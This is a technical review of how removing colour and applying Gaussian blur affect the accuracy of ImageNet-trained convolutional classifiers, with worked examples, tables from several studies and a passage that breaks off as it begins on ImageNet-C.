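# What greyscale and Gaussian-blur tests reveal about the cues used by ImageNet-trained convolutional classifiers

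## How images are stripped of colour or blurred, and what is measured

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that has been the standard test for image-recognition software since 2010. The version in common use comes from a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by the competition's organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), describes 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photographs for training and 50,000 for validation (50 per class). Each photograph has a single correct label. Many of the classes are narrow, including 120 dog breeds, whereas the older benchmark PASCAL VOC had one class for all dogs.

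Most of the programs in this literature are convolutional networks. ResNet-50, a 50-layer design from Microsoft with about 25 million adjustable weights, is the usual example. It takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, normally 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value at each. Every layer slides small filters across the grid it receives and passes on a map of where each filter matched. Early filters cover a few pixels. Later ones combine the earlier results and so respond to larger regions. At the end the network averages its last maps over the whole picture and computes 1,000 scores z, one per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one:

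pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the highest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

Training adjusts the filters until the correct class tends to get a high probability. This can exploit any helpful regularity in the photographs, so a network might recognise a cat by its outline, ears, fur or colour. One way to find out which cues it uses is to remove information from the photographs and measure how much accuracy drops. Removing colour and blurring are among the simplest ways to do this. ImageNet-trained networks lose some accuracy without colour and much more under blur, but researchers disagree about what these losses reveal about the cues.

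### The cues

In a photograph of a ginger tabby cat sitting on a lawn in front of a brick wall, the cat's global shape is its overall outline and the arrangement of its parts, with the head above the body and the tail curling round the feet. Local shape is the contours and parts that fit inside a small region, such as an ear or a paw. Texture is the fine, repeated pattern of a surface, such as the fur, grass or bricks. Colour is the orange of the coat and the green of the lawn.

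Studies define texture differently. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) counts repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail as texture, and the information in contours and spatial arrangement as shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by repetition. It defines texture as a pattern that recurs in patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb, and shape as geometry that does not repeat. It illustrates local shape with an iPod and a comic book, which both have rectangular outlines and differ only in the structures inside.

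Burgert and colleagues would seem to class a small nick in the cat's ear as texture because it is fine detail, while Kim and colleagues would class it as shape because it does not repeat. This difference in definitions matters for blur, which removes fine detail whether or not it repeats.

### Removing colour

Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values of each pixel by one brightness value. The usual formula appears in OpenCV's *Color conversions*, part of the manual of a widely used image-processing library:

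Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

The network takes three channels as input, so the software then copies Y into all three. The weights are unequal because the eye is most sensitive to green and least to blue. Howse and Minichino (2020), in *Learning OpenCV 4 Computer Vision with Python 3*, trace them to CCIR 601, a telecommunications standard of 1982. The formula uses colour values as image files store them, after a non-linear adjustment called gamma correction. Y is therefore strictly "luma", the term used in oneAPI's *RGB/RGBA to Grayscale Color Conversion*, and is an approximation of brightness, not a measure of physical light.

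Converting an image to greyscale can also erase edges. Suppose the cat's coat has the values (200, 100, 50) on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the lawn behind it has (60, 170, 57). The coat comes out at 59.8 + 58.7 + 5.7 = 124.2 and the lawn at 17.9 + 99.8 + 6.5 = 124.2. The boundary between them is clear in colour, but in greyscale the cat has no outline along that stretch. Some different colours must become the same grey, because there are about 16.8 million colours and only 256 greys. Which edges disappear depends on the weights. OpenCV also has a conversion to another colour system, XYZ, whose brightness coordinate uses weights of 0.213, 0.715 and 0.072. With those weights, the coat would come out at 118 and the lawn at 138, leaving a faint edge.

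Exact ties are probably rare in photographs, because light and shade vary across any surface, so weakened edges must be much more common than vanished ones. Published measurements do not establish how common either is. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared greyscale images with their originals on two measures of edge structure and got 0.996 and 0.995, where 1 means no change. But they took these measures from Burgert and colleagues, who define them on greyscale images. If Jiang and colleagues kept that definition, an edge made of hue alone was missing from both sides of the comparison, and the result is no evidence against such losses.

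### Blurring

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, in each colour channel separately. The weights follow a bell curve, which Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, write as

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²) / (2σ²))

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the pixel, and σ (sigma) is the width of the bell curve, in pixels. At sigma 1, a pixel's original value makes up about 16% of its blurred value. This share falls to 4% at sigma 2 and 0.25% at sigma 8.

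It helps to think of a picture as a sum of stripe patterns, some broad and some very fine. Spatial frequency, f, says how fine a pattern is: it counts the cycles, each one light and one dark stripe, per pixel or per image width. Blur leaves every stripe pattern where it was and lowers its contrast. The Fourier transform of a bell curve is another bell curve, so the fraction of a pattern's amplitude that remains is

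H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

with f in cycles per pixel. Setting H to one half gives f = √(ln 2 / 2π²) / σ, or about 0.187/σ. Across an image 224 pixels wide that makes 42/σ cycles. The amplitude therefore halves at 42 cycles per image for sigma 1, at 21 for sigma 2 and at about 5 for sigma 8. For scale, the finest pattern that 224 pixels can hold, alternating light and dark columns, has 112 cycles.

Blurring reduces amplitude gradually as frequency rises. At half the halving frequency, 84% of the amplitude remains, and at twice the halving frequency, about 6% remains. The table applies the formula to the cat, using made-up but plausible spacings.

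| Pattern | Spacing (pixels) | Cycles per image | Left at sigma 1 | Left at sigma 2 | Left at sigma 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands of fur | 4 | 56 | 29% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Stripes of the tabby coat | 16 | 14 | 93% | 73% | 0.7% |
| Light body against darker ground | 112 | 2 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

A sharp edge contains all spatial frequencies, so contours do not fit into one row of a table organised by frequency. Blur turns the edge's sudden step into a ramp that rises from 10% to 90% of its height over about 2.6 sigma, or roughly 5 pixels at sigma 2 and 20 at sigma 8. A cat's ear 25 pixels across still has recognisable sides at sigma 2 but hardly any at sigma 8, though the whole cat remains visible as a soft blob.

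### Sigma, kernel size and resolution

The bell curve never quite reaches zero, so software cuts it off at the border of a square window. The side of that window, in pixels, is the kernel size, k. A user who specifies only the kernel size leaves sigma to the program, and OpenCV's *Image Filtering* gives the rule:

σ = 0.3 · ((k − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8

By default, an 11-pixel kernel gets a sigma of 2 and a 31-pixel kernel gets a sigma of 5. PyTorch's equivalent function, *gaussian_blur*, has the same default. This default is meant to keep most of the bell curve inside the window, according to the documentation of the Machine Vision Toolbox, another image library. The window extends 2.5 sigma to either side of the centre with 11 pixels and 3 sigma with 31.

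Researchers can also set kernel size and sigma by hand, in which case kernel size alone doesn't determine the blur. Burgert and colleagues mostly pair an 11-pixel kernel with sigma 2, which matches the default. In a side test, though, they use sigmas from 0.66 at 5 pixels to 2.33 at 15 pixels, where the defaults would be 1.1 and 2.6. A large sigma in a small window is more misleading. With sigma 8 in an 11-pixel window, a pixel at the middle of the window's edge gets 82% of the central pixel's weight. The operation is then close to a plain average over the window, its real spread is about 3 pixels, and the formula for H(f) no longer describes it.

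Sigma is measured in pixels, so the effect of a given sigma depends on the image's resolution. For an image W pixels wide, Gaussian blur halves the amplitude at 0.187 · W/σ cycles per image. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues class sigma 2 as strong blur for CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide. At that width, sigma 2 halves the amplitude at 3 cycles per image, which would take sigma 14 on a 224-pixel image. EfficientNet-B5, one of the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested, was trained on images 456 pixels wide. At that width, sigma 2 has about the same effect as sigma 1 at 224 pixels.

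The effect of a blur also depends on whether it is applied before or after the image is resized. Blurring a 500-pixel photograph at sigma 2 and then shrinking it to 224 pixels is equivalent to blurring the smaller image at a sigma of about 0.9. A description of a test therefore needs to include the sigma, the image size and whether the blur came before or after resizing.

### Retained accuracy

Greyscale and blur tests aim to measure reliance, which is how much a classifier depends on a cue to recognise ordinary images correctly. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this from preference, which is about which cue determines the answer when cues disagree.

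Networks differ in accuracy even on unaltered images, so the usual measure is retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. A network that classifies 80% of the originals and 40% of the blurred versions correctly retains 40/80, or 50%, of its accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report this plain ratio, as do Burgert and colleagues when they compare networks with people.

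The plain ratio does not fall to zero when a network has lost everything. With 16 equally common categories, blind guessing is right 1/16 of the time, or 6.25%, and a guessing network in the example above would still "retain" 7.8%. For comparisons across datasets Burgert and colleagues therefore subtract chance from both figures:

(accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance)

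With 16 categories, chance accuracy is 6.25%, so the chance-corrected ratio for a fall from 80% to 40% is (40 − 6.25)/(80 − 6.25), or about 46%. With 1,000 classes, chance is 0.1%, and the correction only lowers the ratio from 50% to 49.9%. With or without the correction, the ratio doesn't show the absolute size of the loss. For example, the uncorrected ratio is 50% both for a fall from 90% to 45% and for a fall from 50% to 25%.

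### Sixteen categories or a thousand classes

Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that correctly classified 74.2% of ImageNet's validation photographs when choosing among 1,000 classes. The same network got 95.4% right on a smaller set scored by 16 everyday categories, such as dog, bird and airplane. For this broader scoring, the researchers added up the softmax probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and counted an answer as correct if the sum for the right category exceeded 0.5.

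Suppose a classifier shown a blurred photograph of a golden retriever assigns a probability of 0.30 to Labrador, 0.25 to golden retriever, 0.15 to other breeds combined and 0.30 to things that are not dogs. This counts as an error when scored on the 1,000 classes, because golden retriever is not the top class, but as correct when scored on the 16 categories, because the dog probabilities add up to 0.70. Blur often destroys the detail that separates two breeds well before it destroys what separates a dog from an airplane, and scoring on the 16 categories does not detect the earlier loss.

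Burgert and colleagues' figures fit this. They smoothed photographs with a bilateral filter, a kind of blur that spares strong edges, and their ResNet-50 retained 62% of its accuracy on average over the 1,000 classes but 80% on the 16 categories. But part of that gap probably arises because they chose the 800 images of the 16-category set mostly from those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and such images can lose more detail before the model's answer changes.

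Broad scoring also doesn't reduce every loss equally. When Burgert and colleagues cut the photographs into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the tiles, which breaks up local shape, the network retained 24% on the 1,000 classes and only slightly more, 28%, on the 16 categories. The choice of labels can therefore change how cues compare. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. When all labels were allowed, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's class 21%. With a restricted set of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%.

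The 16-category sets are also small. Jiang and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, likewise use 800 images. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points with 800 images and 0.2 with the full 50,000, so a gap of one or two points between networks on the smaller sets is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Three readings of the losses

Blur lowers accuracy much more than greyscale does. One explanation is that the networks classify mainly by fine surface texture, which blur wipes out and greyscale mostly preserves. Burgert and colleagues instead think the networks rely mainly on local shape, such as small contours and parts. On this view, blur lowers accuracy where it also smears those features. A sceptical reading is that a drop in accuracy is not enough to show which cue a network uses. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the drop depends both on how much the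 network relies on a cue and on how much useful information the operation destroyed.

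## How much accuracy is lost when colour is removed

### The 2017 experiment

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) made an early comparison of networks with people in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, three well-known ImageNet networks of the time, on photographs from 16 everyday categories, half in colour and half in greyscale. Three people did the same task. In each trial a person saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The brief exposure and the noise limit how long the brain can process the image. This makes the comparison fairer, because the networks process each image in a single pass from input to output.

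Each person saw 640 photographs in colour and 640 in greyscale, and never the same one twice. The networks classified 4,480 of each. On average, removing colour lowered accuracy by 4.81 percentage points for the networks and 1.88 for the people.

| Network or person | Drop in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 7.72 | 6.55 to 8.90 |
| VGG-16 | 3.79 | 2.97 to 4.62 |
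| GoogLeNet | 2.90 | 2.04 to 3.76 |
| Person 1 | 0.47 | −2.91 to 3.85 |
| Person 2 | 1.25 | −2.33 to 4.83 |
| Person 3 | 3.91 | 0.10 to 7.72 |

Geirhos and colleagues tested too few people to support their conclusion that VGG-16 and GoogLeNet rely on colour somewhat more than the average person does. All three people were male students in their twenties, and one was an author of the paper. The confidence interval for each person's drop in accuracy includes the drops of both networks, and Person 3 lost more accuracy than either network. Only AlexNet clearly did worse than most of the people.

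The photographs also came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably seen many of them in colour. That may have raised the networks' accuracy on the colour versions and made the drop look larger than it would be on new photographs.

These drops are in percentage points. In a companion experiment with greyscale images, AlexNet classified about 84% correctly, and VGG-16 and GoogLeNet between 91% and 94%. If those figures apply here, AlexNet kept roughly 92% of its accuracy without colour, and the other two networks kept 96% to 97%.

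### Newer networks on 16 categories

Two recent studies report how much accuracy a wider range of networks keeps on greyscale images. Both include vision transformers, which compare patches from across the image with one another instead of sliding small filters over it.

| Network | Burgert and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.4% (basic training), 94.8% (modern training) | 87.6% |
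| ConvNeXt | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96.9% | – |
| EfficientNet | 98.7% (B5), 95.7% (V2) | 94.1% |
| MobileNet | 85.9% (V3) | 95.4% (V4) |
| ConvMixer | 89.1% | – |
| InceptionV3 | – | 90.4% |
| Swin (transformer) | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 97.7% | 90.3% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained on captioned images) | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| People | 99.9% | – |

The human figure comes from 20 participants, each of whom saw only one version of any photograph. It is much better evidence than the 2017 data from three observers, and it suggests that people hardly need colour for this task.

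Part of the networks' loss comes from the 0.5 threshold that Burgert and colleagues used in scoring. When they took the top-scoring answer instead, the ResNet-50 with basic training retained 94.4% rather than 92.4%, and ConvNeXtV2 retained 98.4% rather than 96.9%. So the right answer probably still came first for some greyscale images, but with a probability below the threshold.

Merging the two columns into one ranking would be a mistake. Burgert and colleagues favoured images that a ResNet-50 had classified confidently, and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. Jiang and colleagues describe a sample spread evenly over the subclasses of each category, which may not contain the same photographs. They also assigned each prediction to a category without mentioning a threshold.

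The networks also differ, even where they share a name. The EfficientNet-B5 that retained 98.7% was trained on 300 million additional images, and MobileNetV3 and MobileNetV4 are separate designs. A constant correction cannot reconcile the columns, because ViT retained more than Swin in one study and less in the other. The five-point gap for ResNet-50 is also larger than chance alone would normally produce with 800 images.

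Comparisons within each column are safer. The convolutional networks retained an average of 94% of their accuracy in the first study and 91% in the second, with individual networks between 86% and 99%. The transformers retained an average of 97% and 96%, respectively.

### The loss on a thousand classes

Removing colour reduces accuracy more when a network must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested many networks on 49,101 validation photographs, excluding those that were already greyscale. Their ResNet's accuracy fell from 78.3% in colour to 67.4% in greyscale, so it retained 86% of its original accuracy. AlexNet fell from 56.7% to 32.6%, retaining only 57%. The best version of EfficientNet-B7, a much larger and later network, fell from 86.8% to 80.9%, retaining 93%.

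Unlike the other studies, De and Pedersen removed colour by setting each pixel's saturation to zero, which replaces its three values with the largest of them. The ginger coat (200, 100, 50) and the lawn (60, 170, 57) from the earlier example then become 200 and 170, so the edge between them, which vanishes under the usual formula, survives, though other edges disappear. Even so, *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar loss for its baseline network, which fell from 73.90% to 62.45%, retaining 85% of its accuracy.

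As with blur, finer labels probably explain part of the difference from the 16-category results, but the choice of categories also matters. Geirhos and colleagues used five kinds of animal (bears, birds, cats, dogs and elephants), five kinds of vehicle (airplanes, bicycles, boats, cars and trucks) and six everyday objects (bottles, chairs, clocks, keyboards, knives and ovens). None is a food, and most are manufactured objects that come in many colours. GoogLeNet lost 2.9 points on this set and 10.9 points on the 1,000 classes in De and Pedersen's test, though the two tests also used different photographs and different methods of removing colour.

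### Classes that depend on colour

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) examined which classes lose accuracy when colour is removed. They converted ImageNet's validation photographs to greyscale, classified them with GoogLeNet and compared the results with those for the colour versions, both for single classes and for groups such as fruits or wheeled vehicles.

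| Group or class | Change without colour (points) |
|---|---|
| Lifeboats | −84 |
| Dishes | −67 |
| Fruits | −60 |
| Tennis balls | −58 |
| Jack-o'-lanterns | −48 |
| Vegetables | −43 |
| Lipsticks | −42 |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3 |
| Measuring instruments | −1 |
| Electronic equipment | 0 |
| Seats | 0 |

There is some doubt about what these numbers measure. Alsallakh and colleagues describe them as changes in "group-level precision", which they define as the share of images classified into a group that belong to it. They define recall as the share of a group's images that are classified into it. Suppose GoogLeNet classifies 30 out of 100 greyscale photographs of fruit into the fruit group, and puts no other images there. Its precision for fruit is then 100%, and its recall is 30%.

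The paper then describes food photographs that GoogLeNet mistook for tableware, cookware, containers, fungi or fish. These errors lower the recall of the food groups but don't affect their precision. The paper also switches from "precision" to "accuracy" when it reports the drops. Recall therefore seems the more likely meaning, but the paper doesn't settle it, so "GoogLeNet lost 60 points of accuracy on fruit" is a reasonable but uncertain reading. On either measure, a lemon classified as an orange still counts as correct for the fruit group, so the losses for individual fruits could be larger.

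Alsallakh and colleagues found that the groups with little or no loss of accuracy varied strongly in colour in the training photographs, so colour was of little help in learning them. Lifeboats and tennis balls, by contrast, had characteristic colours, and GoogLeNet relied on those colours even though the objects also have distinctive shapes.

For strawberries, the researchers examined individual units inside GoogLeNet. The four most relevant units at one intermediate layer responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps, and triangular natural objects. Greyscale strawberries did not activate the red-object unit, and the network often misclassified them. It also often misclassified unripe strawberries.

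Losses of this size can easily go unnoticed in an overall average. If 30 of the 1,000 classes each lost 60 percentage points and the rest lost nothing, average accuracy would fall by only 1.8 points.

Figures for single classes need some caution, however. Burgert and colleagues found that most ImageNet classes depend less on colour than on local shape, but they list sunglasses, tank suits, ladles, coffeepots, chains and tam-tams (a kind of gong) among the classes with unusually strong reliance on colour. Few of these have a typical colour. One explanation is noise, since each class has only 50 validation photographs. A class with 40% accuracy starts from 20 correct answers, so losing 8 of them lowers its retained accuracy to 60%. ImageNet also has two overlapping classes, "sunglass" and "sunglasses", as Alsallakh and colleagues point out, and a slight change to an image could switch the answer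 from one to the other.

### Wrong colours

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, compared missing colours with wrong ones. They made the wrong colours by moving the green values into the red channel, the blue values into the green channel and the red values into the blue channel. A cat's coat of (200, 100, 50) becomes (100, 50, 200), which is violet, and a lawn of (60, 170, 57) becomes (170, 57, 60), which is red. Unlike greyscale conversion, this swap loses no information, since moving the channels back restores the photograph exactly.

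The test images came from six smaller datasets instead of the full ImageNet. In one set of experiments, Singh and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on each dataset in natural colours. In another, they first trained it with randomly swapped channels and other colour changes, and then on natural colours. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Original | Greyscale | Swapped | Greyscale, after swap training | Swapped, after swap training |
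|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 broad classes) | 88.1 | 80.6 | 73.5 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| Oxford Pets (37 breeds) | 88.5 | 72.1 | 61.6 | 77.7 | 85.8 |
| Oxford Flowers (102 kinds) | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 | 45.4 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 61.4 | 34.1 | 31.5 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 47.5 | 24.4 | 22.0 | 25.8 | 32.1 |

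With ordinary training, swapping colours reduces accuracy more than converting images to greyscale on all six datasets, although the colour-swapped images contain more information. The likely reason is that greyscale only removes a cue, while a wrong colour can count as evidence for a wrong class. As an invented example, suppose a strawberry's shape and surface give the strawberry class a score of 5 and the jellyfish class a score of 2, and that red adds 2 to strawberry while blue adds 4 to jellyfish. The classifier would label a red strawberry correctly, by 7 to 2, and a grey one correctly, by 5 to 2, but it would label a blue one a jellyfish, by 6 to 5.

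Singh and colleagues offer another explanation, that swapped images look less like the training images. They compared how often each brightness value occurs in each channel before and after each change. On a scale where 0 means no difference, greyscale versions of STL-10 scored 0.06 and swapped versions 0.10. Both explanations could be true, and the accuracies alone can't distinguish between them.

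After swap training the order reverses, and greyscale becomes the harder condition on every dataset. The network has learned to cope with wrong colours, so it can again use the information that survives in swapped images. However, swap training lowered accuracy on the bird photographs in natural colours from 77.4% to 71.5%.

The drop in accuracy on greyscale images also varies greatly between datasets. With ordinary training, the network retained 91% of its accuracy on the broad classes of STL-10 but only 40% on the bird species. Pretraining on ImageNet also reduced the drop. Without colour, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the flowers fell from 92.0% to 16.9%, while the pretrained version in the table fell from 97.4% to 64.8%.

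### Other colour changes

The tests by De and Pedersen cover 15 colour changes on ImageNet itself. The table shows most of them for their ResNet.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.3% |
| Only 64 different colours per image | 76.5% |
| Green–red differences removed | 72.0% |
| Narrower range of colours, as in newsprint | 71.6% |
| Blue–yellow differences removed | 69.8% |
| All hues turned to red | 67.6% |
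| All colour removed | 67.4% |
| Blue channel set to zero (yellow cast) | 67.0% |
| Red channel set to zero (cyan cast) | 60.6% |
| Green channel set to zero (magenta cast) | 48.6% |
| Only green channel kept | 44.4% |
| Only red channel kept | 43.3% |
| Only blue channel kept | 18.6% |

Exact shades seem to matter little, since the ResNet lost less than two points when each image was limited to 64 colours. Strong colour casts reduced accuracy far more than greyscale did, and the errors are consistent with wrong colours acting as misleading evidence. The networks often classified blue images as jellyfish, other underwater objects or night scenes. When all hues were changed to red, their errors tended towards classes such as meat market, pomegranate and red wine.

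The blue-only test changes more than colour. It discards everything in the red and green channels and makes the picture very dark. By the usual brightness formula, a white surface drops from 255 to 29. Some of the fall in accuracy to 18.6% must come from these changes.

Giving images the wrong colour doesn't always reduce accuracy more than removing colour does. Turning all hues to red lowered the ResNet's accuracy about as much as removing colour, and GoogLeNet was more accurate on red images (65.7%) than on grey ones (58.9%). Images in shades of red still show which areas are vivid and which are pale, and this may make up for the misleading hue.

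### Why a small loss does not mean that colour is ignored

Colour is rarely needed to recognise broad categories. Without it, most networks keep about 90% of their accuracy or more, and people keep nearly all of theirs. But colour can determine whether foods, some bird species and objects with a standard colour are classified correctly.

A network may be using colour even if removing it hardly changes accuracy, because accuracy only measures whether the correct class gets the highest score. If orange fur raises the score for "cat" in a photograph where the ears and whiskers are enough to identify the animal, removing the colour lowers that score, but the network still classifies the photograph as a cat.

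*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found that about 40% of the units in the first convolutional layer of VGG-M, another ImageNet-trained network, and about 30% in the second were selective for colour. The share was lower in deeper layers. These counts are weak evidence that the network relies on colour, because a colour-selective unit early in the network need not influence the final answer. The swapped-channel results are more direct evidence. On the ten broad classes of STL-10, greyscale lowered accuracy by 7.5 points and swapping the colour channels lowered it by 14.7, even though swapping removes less information. Swapping also alters the pattern of light and dark, which may account for part of the difference, but there is no other obvious reason for a network that ignored colour to do so much worse on the swapped images.

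## How accuracy falls as Gaussian blur grows

Converting each blur's sigma to a halving frequency makes it easier to compare studies that blurred images of different sizes. The halving frequency is the number of cycles per image at which a pattern keeps half its amplitude after blurring, and it falls as the blur gets stronger.

Some direct evidence supports converting blur to a common scale. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) compared blurring images of tissue cells before resizing with blurring them afterwards. The results were similar once both blurs were expressed at the same spatial scale.

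### The first tests

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs, ten per class. The networks were the Caffe Reference Model (a version of AlexNet), VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They blurred the photographs with a Gaussian filter, increasing its standard deviation (sigma) from 1 to 9 in steps of 1.

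Dodge and Karam do not give the size of the images they blurred. If the images were 224 pixels wide, the halving frequency would run from 42 cycles per image at sigma 1 to 4.7 at sigma 9. If they were about 500 pixels wide and were shrunk after blurring, it would run from 94 to 10. Dodge and Karam also set the filter window to four times sigma. If that is the full width, the window cuts off the tails of the Gaussian and makes the blur about an eighth narrower than sigma suggests.

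All four networks lost a lot of accuracy even under moderate blur. Dodge and Karam published the accuracies as curves, not as a table. They judged VGG-16 the most accurate and most resilient network for every kind of distortion they tried. Their finding that VGG-16 and GoogLeNet declined more slowly than the other two was about added noise, not blur.

In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) cropped images to 224 pixels, blurred them with sigmas from 0 to 10, and measured the area under VGG-16's accuracy curve. After training on sharp images only, VGG-16 scored 0.35 for blur and 0.58 for noise on Caltech101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. On the larger Caltech256 it scored 0.20 and 0.34. These scores are average accuracies if 1 stands for perfect accuracy at every level. The blur scores mostly reflect heavy blur, since any sigma above 2 has a halving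 frequency below 21 cycles.

In the 2016 study, Dodge and Karam also compared VGG-16's filter outputs for a sharp photograph of a Persian cat and a copy blurred at sigma 2. The network recognised the sharp version but classified the blurred one as a toy poodle. Blur changed the filter outputs only slightly in the first convolutional layer but greatly in the last. Dodge and Karam concluded that small early changes grow as they pass through the network. This was a single photograph, and because the network misclassified the blurred version, large differences near the output are unsurprising.

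One proposed explanation is that blur lowers accuracy by removing textures that the networks use to classify images. The accuracy curves are not enough to confirm this, because the larger sigmas also blur ears, eyes and outlines.

### VGG-16 from light to heavy blur

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) give more detailed figures for VGG-16, which they trained only on ordinary, mostly sharp photographs and tested on blurred versions of ImageNet's validation set. They resized each photograph so that its shorter side was 384 pixels, blurred it, and then resized it to the scale the network would process. At 384 pixels, a blur of sigma 4 halves contrast at 18 cycles across the shorter side, and a blur of sigma 8 does so at 9.

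They used only these two Gaussian blurs, but they also imitated an out-of-focus lens by averaging the pixels within a disk. A disk of radius r has a halving frequency of about 0.353/r cycles per pixel, so these results can fill in the lighter end of the curve. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five most probable classes. "Scale" is the length of the image's shorter side, in pixels, when the image enters the network.

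| Blur, applied at 384 pixels | Halving frequency (cycles per image) | Scale 128 | Scale 256 | Scale 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Disk, radius 2 | 68 | 74.8% | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Disk, radius 4 | 34 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 66.9% |
| Disk, radius 6 | 23 | 61.0% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| Gaussian, sigma 4 | 18 | 56.3% | 62.4% | 19.8% |
| Disk, radius 8 | 17 | 53.3% | 61.0% | 22.5% |
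| Gaussian, sigma 8 | 9 | 30.2% | 17.4% | 3.4% |

The Gaussian blur with sigma 4 and the disk blur with radius 8 have nearly the same halving frequency and similar accuracies, despite their different shapes. This gives some support for comparing the two kinds of blur in one table.

At scale 256, accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply as blur increases. It drops 7 points from 68 cycles to 34, about 20 from 34 to 17, and 45 from 18 to 9. VGG-16 retains 97% of its accuracy at 68 cycles, 80% at 23, 69% at 18 and 19% at 9.

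Vasiljevic and colleagues also tested a ResNet with the disk blurs and found a pattern similar to VGG-16's. At scale 256, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 92.9% on sharp photographs to 77.1% at radius 6 and 66.1% at radius 8. It therefore retained 71% of its sharp-photograph accuracy at radius 8, compared with 67% for VGG-16.

They also compared VGG-16's internal responses to a sharp photograph and to the same photograph blurred with the radius 8 disk. They recorded only whether each response was positive or zero, and found differences at all five pooling layers, which summarise the responses of the layers before them. Dodge and Karam had found little change at the first convolutional layer, but the two findings are compatible because this test used somewhat heavier blur and examined different layers.

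### Why enlarging a blurred image makes things worse

Within each row of the table, blur has removed the same information from the photographs, but accuracy varies widely with scale. At sigma 4, accuracy is 62.4% at scale 256 and 19.8% at scale 512, although it is equal at the two scales without blur.

Resizing an image scales its blur by the same factor. A sigma of 4 pixels at 384 becomes 5.3 pixels at 512, 2.7 at 256 and 1.3 at 128. An edge that takes 10 pixels to rise from 10% to 90% of its height at 384 takes about 14 pixels at 512 but only 3 or 4 at 128. VGG-16's filters stay the same size in pixels at every scale, and its early filters were trained on mostly sharp edges. A small filter covers only part of a gradual 14-pixel edge, so it responds weakly. Enlarging the image doesn't restore any of the missing detail to compensate.

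Shrinking the photograph has the opposite effect. After a blur of sigma 8, little detail remains above about 20 cycles per image, and an image 128 pixels wide can hold up to 64 cycles. Reducing the photograph to that size therefore discards almost nothing useful and makes the edges steeper. Accuracy rises from 17.4% at scale 256 to 30.2% at scale 128.

This also makes objects smaller than those VGG-16 saw in training, which used scales of 256 and 512, so scale 128 lowers accuracy by 15 points on sharp photographs. Scale 256 is still better at sigma 4, and scale 128 does better only at the heaviest blur.

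Accuracy depends on more than the amount of blur in the network's input. Sigma 4 at scale 256 and sigma 8 at scale 128 both come to 2.7 input pixels, but the accuracies are 62.4% and 30.2%. The scale-128 image has half as many usable cycles, and its objects are half as large. The accuracies are closer at 5.3 input pixels, at 19.8% for sigma 4 at scale 512 and 17.4% for sigma 8 at scale 256.

The halving frequency in cycles per image measures how much detail survives, but accuracy also depends on how wide the blur is in the pixels that reach the network. Some of the loss must come from the mismatch between blurred images and sharp training images, and Vasiljevic and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by briefly training on blurred photographs.

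Averaging predictions over several scales does not stop accuracy from falling as blur grows. Combining scales 256 and 512 gave the best accuracy on sharp photographs, 92.2%, but only 49.8% at sigma 4, well below scale 256 alone.

### Blur in ImageNet-C

The standard test of how classifiers cope with damaged images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet's validation photographs. It has 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Four kinds are blurs:

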